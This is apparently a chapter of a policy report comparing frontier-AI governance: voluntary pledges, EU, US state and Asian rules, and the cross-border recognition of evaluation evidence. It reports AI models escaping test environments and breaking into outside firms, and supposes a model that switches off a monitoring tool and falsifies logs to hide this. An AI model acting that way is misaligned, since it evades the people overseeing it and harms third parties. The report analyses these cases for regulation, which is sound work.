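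But recognising a standard is only one step towards accepting evidence. Sierra Leone would still have to decide whether to accept a British laboratory's finding that a model meets the standard, and the Call does not address that question.

The commitment also does not settle which authority is competent for which developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and the US did not sign. If the competent authority is the one in the developer's home country, the commitment has little effect on them. If it is the one in each country where people use the model, the developers have promised a great deal, perhaps more than they intended. France, Finland and the Netherlands are a further complication because the EU AI Office, rather than a national authority, enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Nobody has yet set the standards that developers promised to comply with strictly.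 The commitment could work once each government had named its authority, the authority had chosen a standard precise enough to test, and the signatories had agreed whose finding counts.

Developers make further promises under this heading, in softer wording. They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently lets no outsiders test its models could argue that continuing to refuse them is consistent with its existing practices.

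Developers make a firmer commitment to maintain mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down a model, including during training and when only their own staff use it. Covering the period before release matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing. The commitment applies only to operations within the developer's control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the company can't shut those copies down. The signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they promise no particular action against it.

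The signatories want rapid alerts about serious incidents and signs that one may be coming. Companies would share this information with each other and with governments, and governments would share it among themselves. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

To be useful, an alert system would need a shared definition of a serious incident, a time limit for reporting, and a contact in each government who is available at all hours. Companies would also want to know what a foreign government may do with a report, since an honest one could become evidence in a lawsuit. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed the Call, four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Call does not specify whom either company should contact if a similar incident happens, or how soon.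 The only firm commitment here is from the governments, which will offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation.

### The American deadlines and what they leave open

The US accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. They agreed to deadlines on 3 December 2026, at a meeting with the Trump administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. SpaceX attended as the owner of xAI. Stan (2026) gives the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.

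The board review is less certain. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, which seems more accurate.

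Outsiders will be able to check whether each company has announced an auditor by 31 December, which makes the accord easier to follow than most of the Hiroshima code. But that deadline applies only to hiring the auditors, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, also points out that the "critical areas" for monitoring are undefined and that there is no deadline for putting the safeguards fully into practice.

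The order of the dates is also odd, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for an auditor to check. Each company also writes those standards, chooses its auditor and pays the bill. This doesn't necessarily make the auditor dishonest, since companies also pay for their own financial audits. But financial auditors work to standards their clients didn't write, and regulators can discipline them. AI auditors have no accreditation scheme, and an auditor that the company controls is not a third party, even if the contract describes it as independent.

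Another problem for a foreign regulator is that the auditor reports to the board. The accord gives no government the right to see the findings and contains no promise of a public summary. The regulator could still ask the company who the auditor was, what access it had and which standard it used. If the company refused to answer even these questions, the regulator would have little reason to give the audit any weight.

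The accord does not cover incident reports either, but the administration has since pressed for them. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility. An incident at Anthropic prompted this. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The demand came within weeks of the signing, which is some evidence that a government can build on a voluntary pledge. The accord also seems to have missed something important, because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed testing incidents before they signed (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

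### How far companies kept earlier pledges

It is too early to judge the three pledges from late 2026. The best evidence on whether companies keep such promises comes from the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. By July 2024, sixteen companies had made them. They promised to test models with internal and external red teams, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward people who report flaws, mark AI-generated content, publish their models' capabilities and limits, research risks to society, and use AI on society's big problems. Much of this list reappears in the Hiroshima code.

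Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 indicators and scored all sixteen companies on them using only public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

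A zero on weight security means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise, not that its models are unprotected. Companies have a fair reason to keep their defences secret, but they could name the security standard they follow, or the firm that checked them against it, without revealing much. Most did neither, and a foreign regulator would be no better able than the researchers to tell which companies protect their models well.

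A high score also doesn't show that a developer works safely. OpenAI scored highest on public disclosure in 2025, at 83%, but its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that the company had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. The rubric didn't test for containment, so a regulator who had used the score to judge how safely OpenAI worked would have been misled.

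*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies under the Seoul commitments. Twenty organisations had signed, so eight had no framework in the study's count, well after the February deadline.

The researchers judged the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every point would have reached 52%. Most of the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk and a capability level at which the company would pause development. Both measures are close to the central commitments the companies had made in Seoul.

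That standard is stricter than the Seoul text, which does not require numbers. The authors work at SaferAI, a French non-profit that campaigns for tighter risk management, and they scored documents, so a company with good practices but a framework short on detail would score badly. Even so, both studies suggest that companies usually produce something when a pledge calls for a document by a certain date, but do much less well on the parts of a pledge that would constrain them or that outsiders can't see.

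### Whether voluntary pledges need teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticized the Paris Call as too weak, Stanciuc reported the day after the signing. The Call sets no shared limits on risk and no penalty for ignoring it. The Washington Times (2024) reported that critics also thought the Seoul commitments fell far short of what was necessary, and an opinion column in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that governments should have made them requirements, with clearer thresholds for triggering further audits.

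The complaint is persuasive largely because the companies compete. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) describes their safety frameworks as serious efforts, but argues that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. On this view, a company will keep a promise while doing so is easy and drop it when a competitor is about to release something better. The Seoul promise not to develop a dangerous model is the kind that would become hard to keep just when it was needed.

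A joint pledge reduces the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, because rivals take on the same burdens. At the White House, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the developers as "moving together as one". But a joint pledge works only if each company can see that the others are keeping it, and the US accord leaves the audits private. Google cannot tell whether Meta's auditor spent six months or two weeks on the job. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers have made no promises under the accord, so they could take business from a signatory that slowed down.

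Defenders of pledges often argue that a company that breaks a public promise looks bad to customers, staff and investors. Outsiders can also check specific promises, which is the only reason researchers could score sixteen companies. The White House scores suggest that reputational pressure has some effect, but it can't work on practices that outsiders can't see, which may be why companies scored so badly on weight security. The argument from reputation therefore depends on companies publishing what they do. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

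Speed is a better argument. OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, and the six companies signed the US accord in September. Legislatures seldom act that fast. Congress was at an impasse, and Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered the principles in an earlier House report on AI "rendered obsolete" by the technology. But carrying out the accord takes longer than signing it. The companies did not agree on their first deadlines until nine weeks after the ceremony, and the audits have no end date.

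The most convincing defence is that a pledge can serve as a first draft of a law. The US accord's signatories allow for this, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the accord was a start and wouldn't be the only thing the signatories ever did. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that it leaves questions unanswered. Londoño works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers self-regulation to law, so the praise carries less weight than this criticism or Londoño's complaint in August, in the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño*, that a voluntary US testing framework wouldn't reassure anyone while it stayed unpublished.

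A voluntary pledge can become part of legal compliance, as it did with safety frameworks. Companies promised in Seoul to write them, and a year later the EU's code of practice included a Safety and Security Framework among the steps for showing compliance with the AI Act. Many companies had written one by then, so the code's drafters had real examples, and developers could hardly call the idea impossible.

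A pledge can also delay a law. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in its absence. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. A class action in California already seeks to hold OpenAI liable for the Hugging Face break-in. A court can order a company to pay damages and hand over documents, which no signatory of a pledge can do. But courts act after the harm and usually take years.

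Pledges can complement liability, because a signed promise can be useful to people with legal powers. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, which might include a company that advertised four layers of controls but had built only two. Duball points out that Trump did not mention the Commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Regulators in other countries can act without his permission. From February, they can ask all six companies for the auditor's name and the minimum standards, both of which a company that has kept the accord will have.

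## How national rules for frontier developers differ

The EU and California already legally require some of what developers promised in Seoul and Washington, and New York will require much of the same from 1 January 2027. South Korea has a law aimed at the same models, but its fines are far smaller. Japan and the UK rely mainly on cooperation. China regulates the same kind of company, but for largely different reasons.

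The differences are easiest to see through a hypothetical company. Northfield is an American developer with annual revenue of $2 billion. It has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations and plans to release it in all seven places in February 2027. This comparison uses the laws as they stand in December 2026.

### What brings Northfield under each law

Four of the seven regimes start from the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Northfield's model took thirty times that. California, New York and South Korea set the threshold at 10²⁶. California and New York reserve most of their duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, while South Korea adds criteria on how advanced a system is and how widely it could affect people.

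A company that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have the heaviest European duties and none of the other three regimes' frontier duties. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety rules assumed that the rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. But they warned that hundreds of models could pass the European threshold within a few years, in a statement reproduced with the rules in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Lawmakers like compute because it is easy to measure before release, but it is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

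China's rules apply once a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much computing power was used to train the model. Models that stay in the laboratory are exempt. Japan and the UK have no threshold because neither has duties that apply only to frontier developers.

### How the European code works

In a few lines, the AI Act requires a developer like Northfield to evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The code of practice expands these duties into a long list of specific steps. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its Safety and Security chapter is for those whose models pose systemic risk.

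If Northfield signs, it first writes a Safety and Security Framework. For each of four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and large-scale manipulation), it defines measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when a future model will reach the next tier. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes in testing. It must finish the Framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

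Northfield still chooses its own tiers, as it would under the Seoul commitments, but it must justify them to an authority that can disagree. The code also holds signatories to the "state of the art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. This stops a company from just matching its rivals, but compliance is hard to judge because nobody has written down what the state of the art in AI safety is.

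The second document is the Model Report, which Northfield gives the AI Office by the time it releases the model. It contains the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It also contains all relevant test results and explains how the testers ran and scored each test and how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities. For each test, Northfield supplies at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

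Those samples help regulators interpret test scores. A score of 12% on a test of laboratory skills may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it refused most of the questions, or that a software bug cut its answers short. A regulator who reads five transcripts can often tell which. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Northfield must update the report at least every six months while the model remains among its most capable, unless little has changed. If Northfield needs more time at release, it can send a shorter interim report and complete the full one within 15 business days, provided the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith.

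The code requires Northfield to have outside evaluators test the model unless it is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or Northfield searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators get access to the version with the fewest safeguards and adequate time to test it, which the code suggests is 20 business days in most cases. After release, Northfield must also give independent evaluators free access and may not retaliate if they publish what they find. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

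An independent evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A fee for a single test probably doesn't amount to dependence. A small testing firm that earns half its income from Northfield is a harder case, and there are few testing firms to choose from.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Northfield has to publish summaries of the two documents only as far as is "necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it can remove commercially sensitive material.

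### Signing the code or proving compliance another way

Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Microsoft also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign when the code came out in July 2025.

Companies that sign the code get an agreed list of things to show the AI Office. The code's introduction states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, slightly overstates the benefit of signing by calling it a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code complies with the Act. The Act reserves that phrase for formal European standards, which don't yet exist for these models.

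A developer that doesn't sign the EU's code of practice has to draw up its own list of measures. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest comparing those measures with the code's and explaining the gaps. They also warn that the developer may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. In return, it has more freedom. For example, it doesn't have to send five random samples from each test. Signatories have two to fifteen days to report a serious incident, while the Act requires only that developers report it "without undue delay". Not signing might save a developer some work, but the AI Office could find its measures inadequate.

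### What enforcement has brought since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to begin with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues." The Commission keeps its formal powers, which include asking a company to withdraw a model from the market, for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Under an implementing regulation, it can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

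According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the first requests for information covered how companies protect models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access outside evaluators get, what companies did about those evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

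OpenAI and Anthropic have received the closest attention, because models from both broke into outside organisations during tests in the summer. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Uuk reports that the Commission followed up in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

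The Commission had opened no formal case by 5 December. It could open its first cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, in December or January, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Northfield's maximum would be $60 million.

A case would have to settle whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats as the central question in the dispute. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in the coverage think this puts the summer's incidents out of reach. A reasonable reply is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and a model that is attacking a real company is arguably being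 tested in those conditions, whatever its developer intended. Signatories of the code have also accepted that their duties apply during development, before release, but the code is voluntary and the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act.

The other weakness is the AI Office's limited ability to check what it receives, since the transcripts in a Model Report are of little use if nobody has time to read them. An open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify them. In 2025, the code's chairs similarly wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

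### How California holds a company to its own framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on catastrophic risk, but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The state can penalise a developer for failing to follow its own framework.

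The statute requires Northfield to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it decides before release whether its safeguards are good enough, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. It also publishes a transparency report when it releases the model that includes a summary of its risk assessments and the role outsiders played in them. It sends summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

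Suppose Northfield's framework promises that outside biologists will spend four weeks testing every new model, but Northfield gives them only two weeks because a rival is about to release a better model. Northfield has broken its own framework, so California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even though no state law requires testing by biologists. The attorney general doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed or misled. If Northfield told the public that it had kept the promise, knowing that it hadn't, that could be a second violation, because the act forbids false or misleading statements about compliance.

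This approach gives force to frameworks that were previously voluntary. It also lets the rules keep pace with the technology, since companies rewrite their frameworks far more often than legislatures amend statutes. But it rewards companies for drafting their commitments cautiously. A competitor whose framework promises outside testing "where helpful" could give its biologists two days to test without breaching that framework.

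Northfield can also change its framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore lower a standard, release the model and explain the change afterwards. The public justification is still useful, and a foreign regulator should read it closely because it shows which commitment the company found hard to keep. The $1 million penalty is modest for a company of this size, equal to about four and a half hours of Northfield's revenue.

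### How New York's act differs, and what Congress might do

New York's RAISE Act was originally much stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended act drops the prohibition and takes most of its definitions and documents from California.

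The remaining differences are mostly in supervision. Northfield has 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It must also file a statement about its ownership with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers fund the office, which can write further rules. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. Because the department has long experience supervising banks and insurers, it may be a more inquisitive regulator than an emergency services office, even though the legal text is nearly identical.

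Congress could override both acts. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the states' shared requirements into federal law and then pre-empt the states. At about the same time, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal framework, the Great American AI Act. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) warns that if the override took effect before federal testing methods existed, working state law would disappear before anything could replace it. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that Senators Schatz and Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. None of these proposals has become law, so Northfield should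 plan for the state rules.

### South Korea, Japan, the UK and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A developer above the compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Northfield is also big enough to need a representative in the country. These duties resemble the European ones on paper, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and a company can be fined for poor risk management only if it ignores an order to correct it. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

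Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, imposes no fines. Companies are to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance. Northfield would not have to give Japan any documents, but a HAIP report would be the natural one to offer because official guidelines for business refer developers of advanced systems to the Hiroshima code.

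The UK has no statute on frontier models either, but it has the strongest testing body. Its AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 models and has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test their models before release, according to CEPA, a US think tank. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen flaws that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them. The institute can't compel a company to do anything, so Northfield could refuse it access or ignore its findings without breaking the law. Although the UK government has no power to fine developers, it probably knows more about these models than most governments that do, so the severity of penalties is an incomplete basis for ranking regimes.

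In China, Northfield would need to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the model to the public. The national standard for this assessment lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that offends "core socialist values". The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. It must also label AI-generated content. China's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons and loss of control, but a company can file its model without the kind of dangerous-capability test that the European code calls for.

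The table sets out Northfield's position, assuming that it has signed the European code.

| Regime | Trigger | What Northfield writes | Who receives it | What is published | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | 10²⁵ operations | Framework, Model Report, technical documentation | AI Office | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | 2 to 15 days | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
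| **California** | 10²⁶ operations; revenue over $500 million for most duties | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services (summaries and incidents) | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| **New York** (from 1 January 2027) | As California | Framework, transparency report, ownership statement | Office in the Department of Financial Services | As California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
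| **South Korea** | 10²⁶ operations and further criteria | Results of risk assessment and management | Ministry of Science and ICT | Notices to users and labels on content | No fixed deadline | 30 million won |
| **Japan** | None | Nothing compulsory | No one | Nothing compulsory | None | None |
| **UK** | None | Nothing specific to frontier AI | AI Security Institute, by agreement | Nothing compulsory | None specific to AI | None specific to AI |
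| **China** | Offering the service to the public | Security assessment, algorithm filing | Cyberspace Administration | Labels on content | 4 hours for larger cyber incidents, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Fines under general cyber and data laws; suspension |

### One break-in, and who would hear of it

Suppose that in March 2027, a month after release, Northfield is still testing its model's hacking skills. The model finds a flaw in the test environment, gets onto the internet and breaks into a small German hosting company, where it copies customer records. Cleaning up costs €300,000 and nobody is hurt. The model does not try to hide any of this from Northfield, whose staff discover it on Wednesday 3 March.

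Under the EU code this is very likely a "serious cybersecurity breach", a category that includes cyberattacks. Northfield has five days, so its first report must reach the AI Office by Monday 8 March. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The developer would probably not report the break-in to California, because it fits none of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53. Two of them, theft of or tampering with model weights and loss of control, count only if someone is killed or injured. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.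 The 15-day reporting limit, which would have expired on 18 March, therefore never starts. New York's amended act uses the same categories, so its 72-hour limit doesn't start either.

None of the other four governments would be certain to receive a report. The German hosting company may have to report the stolen records to a data protection authority within 72 hours, but may know very little about the model that took them.

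In a second case, there is no break-in, but Northfield's staff find that a model they use internally has switched off a monitoring tool and written false log entries to cover it up. If this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, Northfield must tell New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days. In Europe, the event looks like what the code calls a near miss, because nobody has suffered harm and no breach has occurred outside the company. Northfield would have to consider whether to revise its Model Report, but it would probably have no incident to report within days. This reverses the outcome of the break-in, which Northfield would report in Europe but not to either state.

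The European reporting duty is less certain than the first example suggests. The code lists cyberattacks, but the Act's definition of a serious incident refers to death, damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. A non-signatory could argue that a €300,000 break-in does not meet this definition. If the model had been unreleased, Northfield could also have claimed the research exemption. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting among the questions the code leaves unanswered.

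This uncertainty has already had an effect. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, according to earlier coverage linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It filed no formal report on the later RubyGems incident, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI may have broken the rule or judged that the incident wasn't serious enough to report.

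In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, with 29 items, seven of them compulsory, grouped under eight headings. With a shared format, Northfield could describe the event once, and officials in Brussels, Sacramento and Seoul could add their incidents together without first working out whether one country's "harm type" was another's "impact". *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission's draft guidance on incidents is meant to align with the framework.

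The framework wouldn't change what has to be reported, when or to whom. California would have a good form for reporting the hosting company break-in but no right to receive the report. Many countries lack even fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference and found such arrangements in fewer than 30% of them.

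### Whether the rules are converging

OpenAI's June proposal describes the state laws as evidence of a "meaningful consensus" that fits with international approaches. The company has an interest in this view, because a consensus makes a single federal law look easy to write. Still, the rules do have much in common. New York's legislature replaced much of its own text with California's. The EU, California and New York all expect a published or filed framework, a report at release and notice of serious incidents. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates models, has drafted a sample framework that follows the European code and adds a section on risks from internal use, which California's law covers. Northfield could probably use one long document in all three places.

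Khan takes the opposite view because the existing codes and laws "do not share definitions, thresholds, or reporting formats". For example, a signatory of the European code has to appoint independent evaluators unless an exception applies, whereas a company in California has to describe its approach to using them, and a sentence admitting that it seldom does so might be enough. Both companies' frameworks would have a heading called "External evaluation". The meaning of "assessment" differs even more, since in Europe it may mean testing whether a model can help to make a pathogen, and in China whether it answers political questions acceptably.

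The evidence fits both views if one is about documents and the other is about duties. The documents are converging, at least in Europe and the two American states, while the duties behind them are not. Convergence in the documents alone is still useful. Christoph argues that regulators could agree on what an evaluation report must contain without first agreeing on how safe a model must be. A company would then prepare one package instead of five.

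But a regulator in another country can't treat a document as proof that its author met the duty usually associated with it. If Northfield shows its Californian framework to officials in Seoul, they can see what the company promised and ask whether it kept its word. They would still need to find out whether outside biologists tested the model, and for how long. The Model Report is the document most likely to contain that information, but Northfield has to provide it in full only to the AI Office.

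## Legal ways for one country to accept another's evidence

If Northfield gave officials in Seoul its full Model Report, Korean law would determine what they could do with it. They might read it as background and then ask Northfield for more. Or they might accept it as the risk assessment that Northfield owes the Ministry of Science and ICT, leaving the company nothing further to file. Accepting the report this way takes far more trust than reading it as background, and governments use different legal forms for different degrees of trust.

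### Four forms of acceptance

The table orders the forms of acceptance from weakest to strongest by how much of the decision in an individual case the accepting country gives up.

| Form | Who decides | What the country accepts | What it can still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliance** | The regulator, case by case | The facts in a foreign report, as one input | The report's conclusions, or the whole report |
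| **Unilateral acceptance ("deemed compliance")** | The accepting country's legislature or regulator, alone | A named outside rule or certificate, in place of a domestic duty | Anything beyond that duty; it can also revoke its own decision |
| **Mutual recognition of testing bodies** | Both governments, by agreement | Results from approved bodies on the other side | Bodies that fail its checks, and single results if the agreement allows |
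| **Equivalence of rules** | The accepting government, after comparing both systems | Compliance with the foreign rule instead of its own | Very little in a single case; it can withdraw the whole decision |

Reliance usually needs no treaty or new law. The Korean ministry might believe the Model Report's statement that the model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks and still conclude that Northfield's safeguards were too weak. But Northfield can't count on reliance when it plans, because another official could ignore the same kind of report next year.

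Under unilateral acceptance, Korea could announce that a Model Report filed in Brussels counts as the Korean filing. It wouldn't need the EU's consent, and it would get nothing in return. Switzerland accepts EU certificates for medical devices this way.

Mutual recognition usually means that each country accepts certificates from approved laboratories in the other, though people often take it to mean that the countries accept each other's rules. A Californian laboratory on Korea's approved list would test Northfield's model against Korean requirements, and Korea would treat the certificate like one from a laboratory in Seoul. Northfield would not need another laboratory to repeat the test, but it would still have to meet both countries' rules.

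Equivalence, the strongest form of acceptance, removes the second set of rules, but it isn't necessarily the most stable form. The EU uses it for personal data. The European Commission can find that another country protects data well enough for companies to send it there freely. The EU's highest court struck down such findings for the US in 2015 and 2020, and thousands of companies lost their legal basis for transfers on the day of each judgment.

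The forms overlap in practice, and there are others. The "indicative list" of approaches from the WTO's committee on technical barriers, reprinted in WTO (2014), includes accepting a supplier's own declaration. For frontier AI, that would mean accepting a developer's self-report, which is roughly what happens now.

### What trade law requires

The WTO treaty on technical barriers requires less of its members on foreign regulations than on foreign test results. Under article 2.7, they owe each other's regulations only "positive consideration", which is a duty to think about accepting them. Exporters of AI models lack the much stronger right in the WTO's separate agreement on food safety, under which an importing country must accept a foreign measure as equivalent once the exporter has objectively shown that it gives the required level of protection.

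Article 6 goes further and obliges members to accept adequate foreign test results whenever possible. The two sides may first need to consult on whether the foreign testers have "adequate and enduring technical competence" and whether to accept results only from bodies that the exporting government has designated. Accreditation against international guides counts as a sign of competence. The treaty only encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements and to let foreign testing bodies take part in their own procedures. A country that accepts foreign results can still carry out reasonable spot checks on its own territory.

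Under one provision, when a supplier changes a product that has already passed, the authorities should limit the new assessment to what they need to be confident that it still complies. This would suit AI quite well because developers update models constantly, and a country that required every test to be repeated after each update would never finish testing.

The treaty's exclusion of services remains a difficulty, although a model built into a toy or a hospital scanner is part of a product. Newer agreements have the same limit. The UK Government's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a chapter of the UK's trade agreement with India, covers measures that may affect "trade in goods". The WTO's services treaty has its own article that allows, but doesn't require, a country to recognise licences and certificates that suppliers obtained abroad. A country that recognises one partner's must give other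 members a fair chance to negotiate the same recognition.

Trade law has a further gap in the US, where the binding rules come from states. A WTO member need only take "such reasonable measures as may be available" to ensure that local governments, including states, comply with the articles on testing. The federal government could probably meet that standard without making California accept foreign evidence. Trade law therefore gives governments terms for discussing recognition and mildly encourages it, but it seems unlikely that one country could use it to force another to accept a frontier evaluation.

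### How accreditation crosses borders

Because the WTO treaty treats accreditation as evidence of competence, a laboratory's accreditation is more useful if other countries trust it. Until the end of 2025, two associations of accreditation bodies ran the arrangements for recognising accreditation across borders. ILAC covered laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF mainly covered certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced both on 1 January 2026. Its single recognition arrangement covers everything the two old ones did, and existing accreditations and marks remain valid during the transition.

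In this system, a national accreditation body examines a laboratory and confirms that it can carry out particular tests. Accreditors from other countries then examine the national body against an international standard, ISO/IEC 17011. If the body passes, the system's other members treat its accreditations like their own.

The slogan overstates what the arrangement can do, because the members are accreditation bodies, not governments. A regulator can ignore an accredited result unless its own law gives the result some effect. That is presumably why the new organisation tells regulators to prepare to cite its arrangement in their laws. The arrangement does have some official standing. According to ILAC's *The World Trade Organization’s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the WTO's committee has recognised that the laboratory arrangement is designed to help economies accept each other's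 test results.

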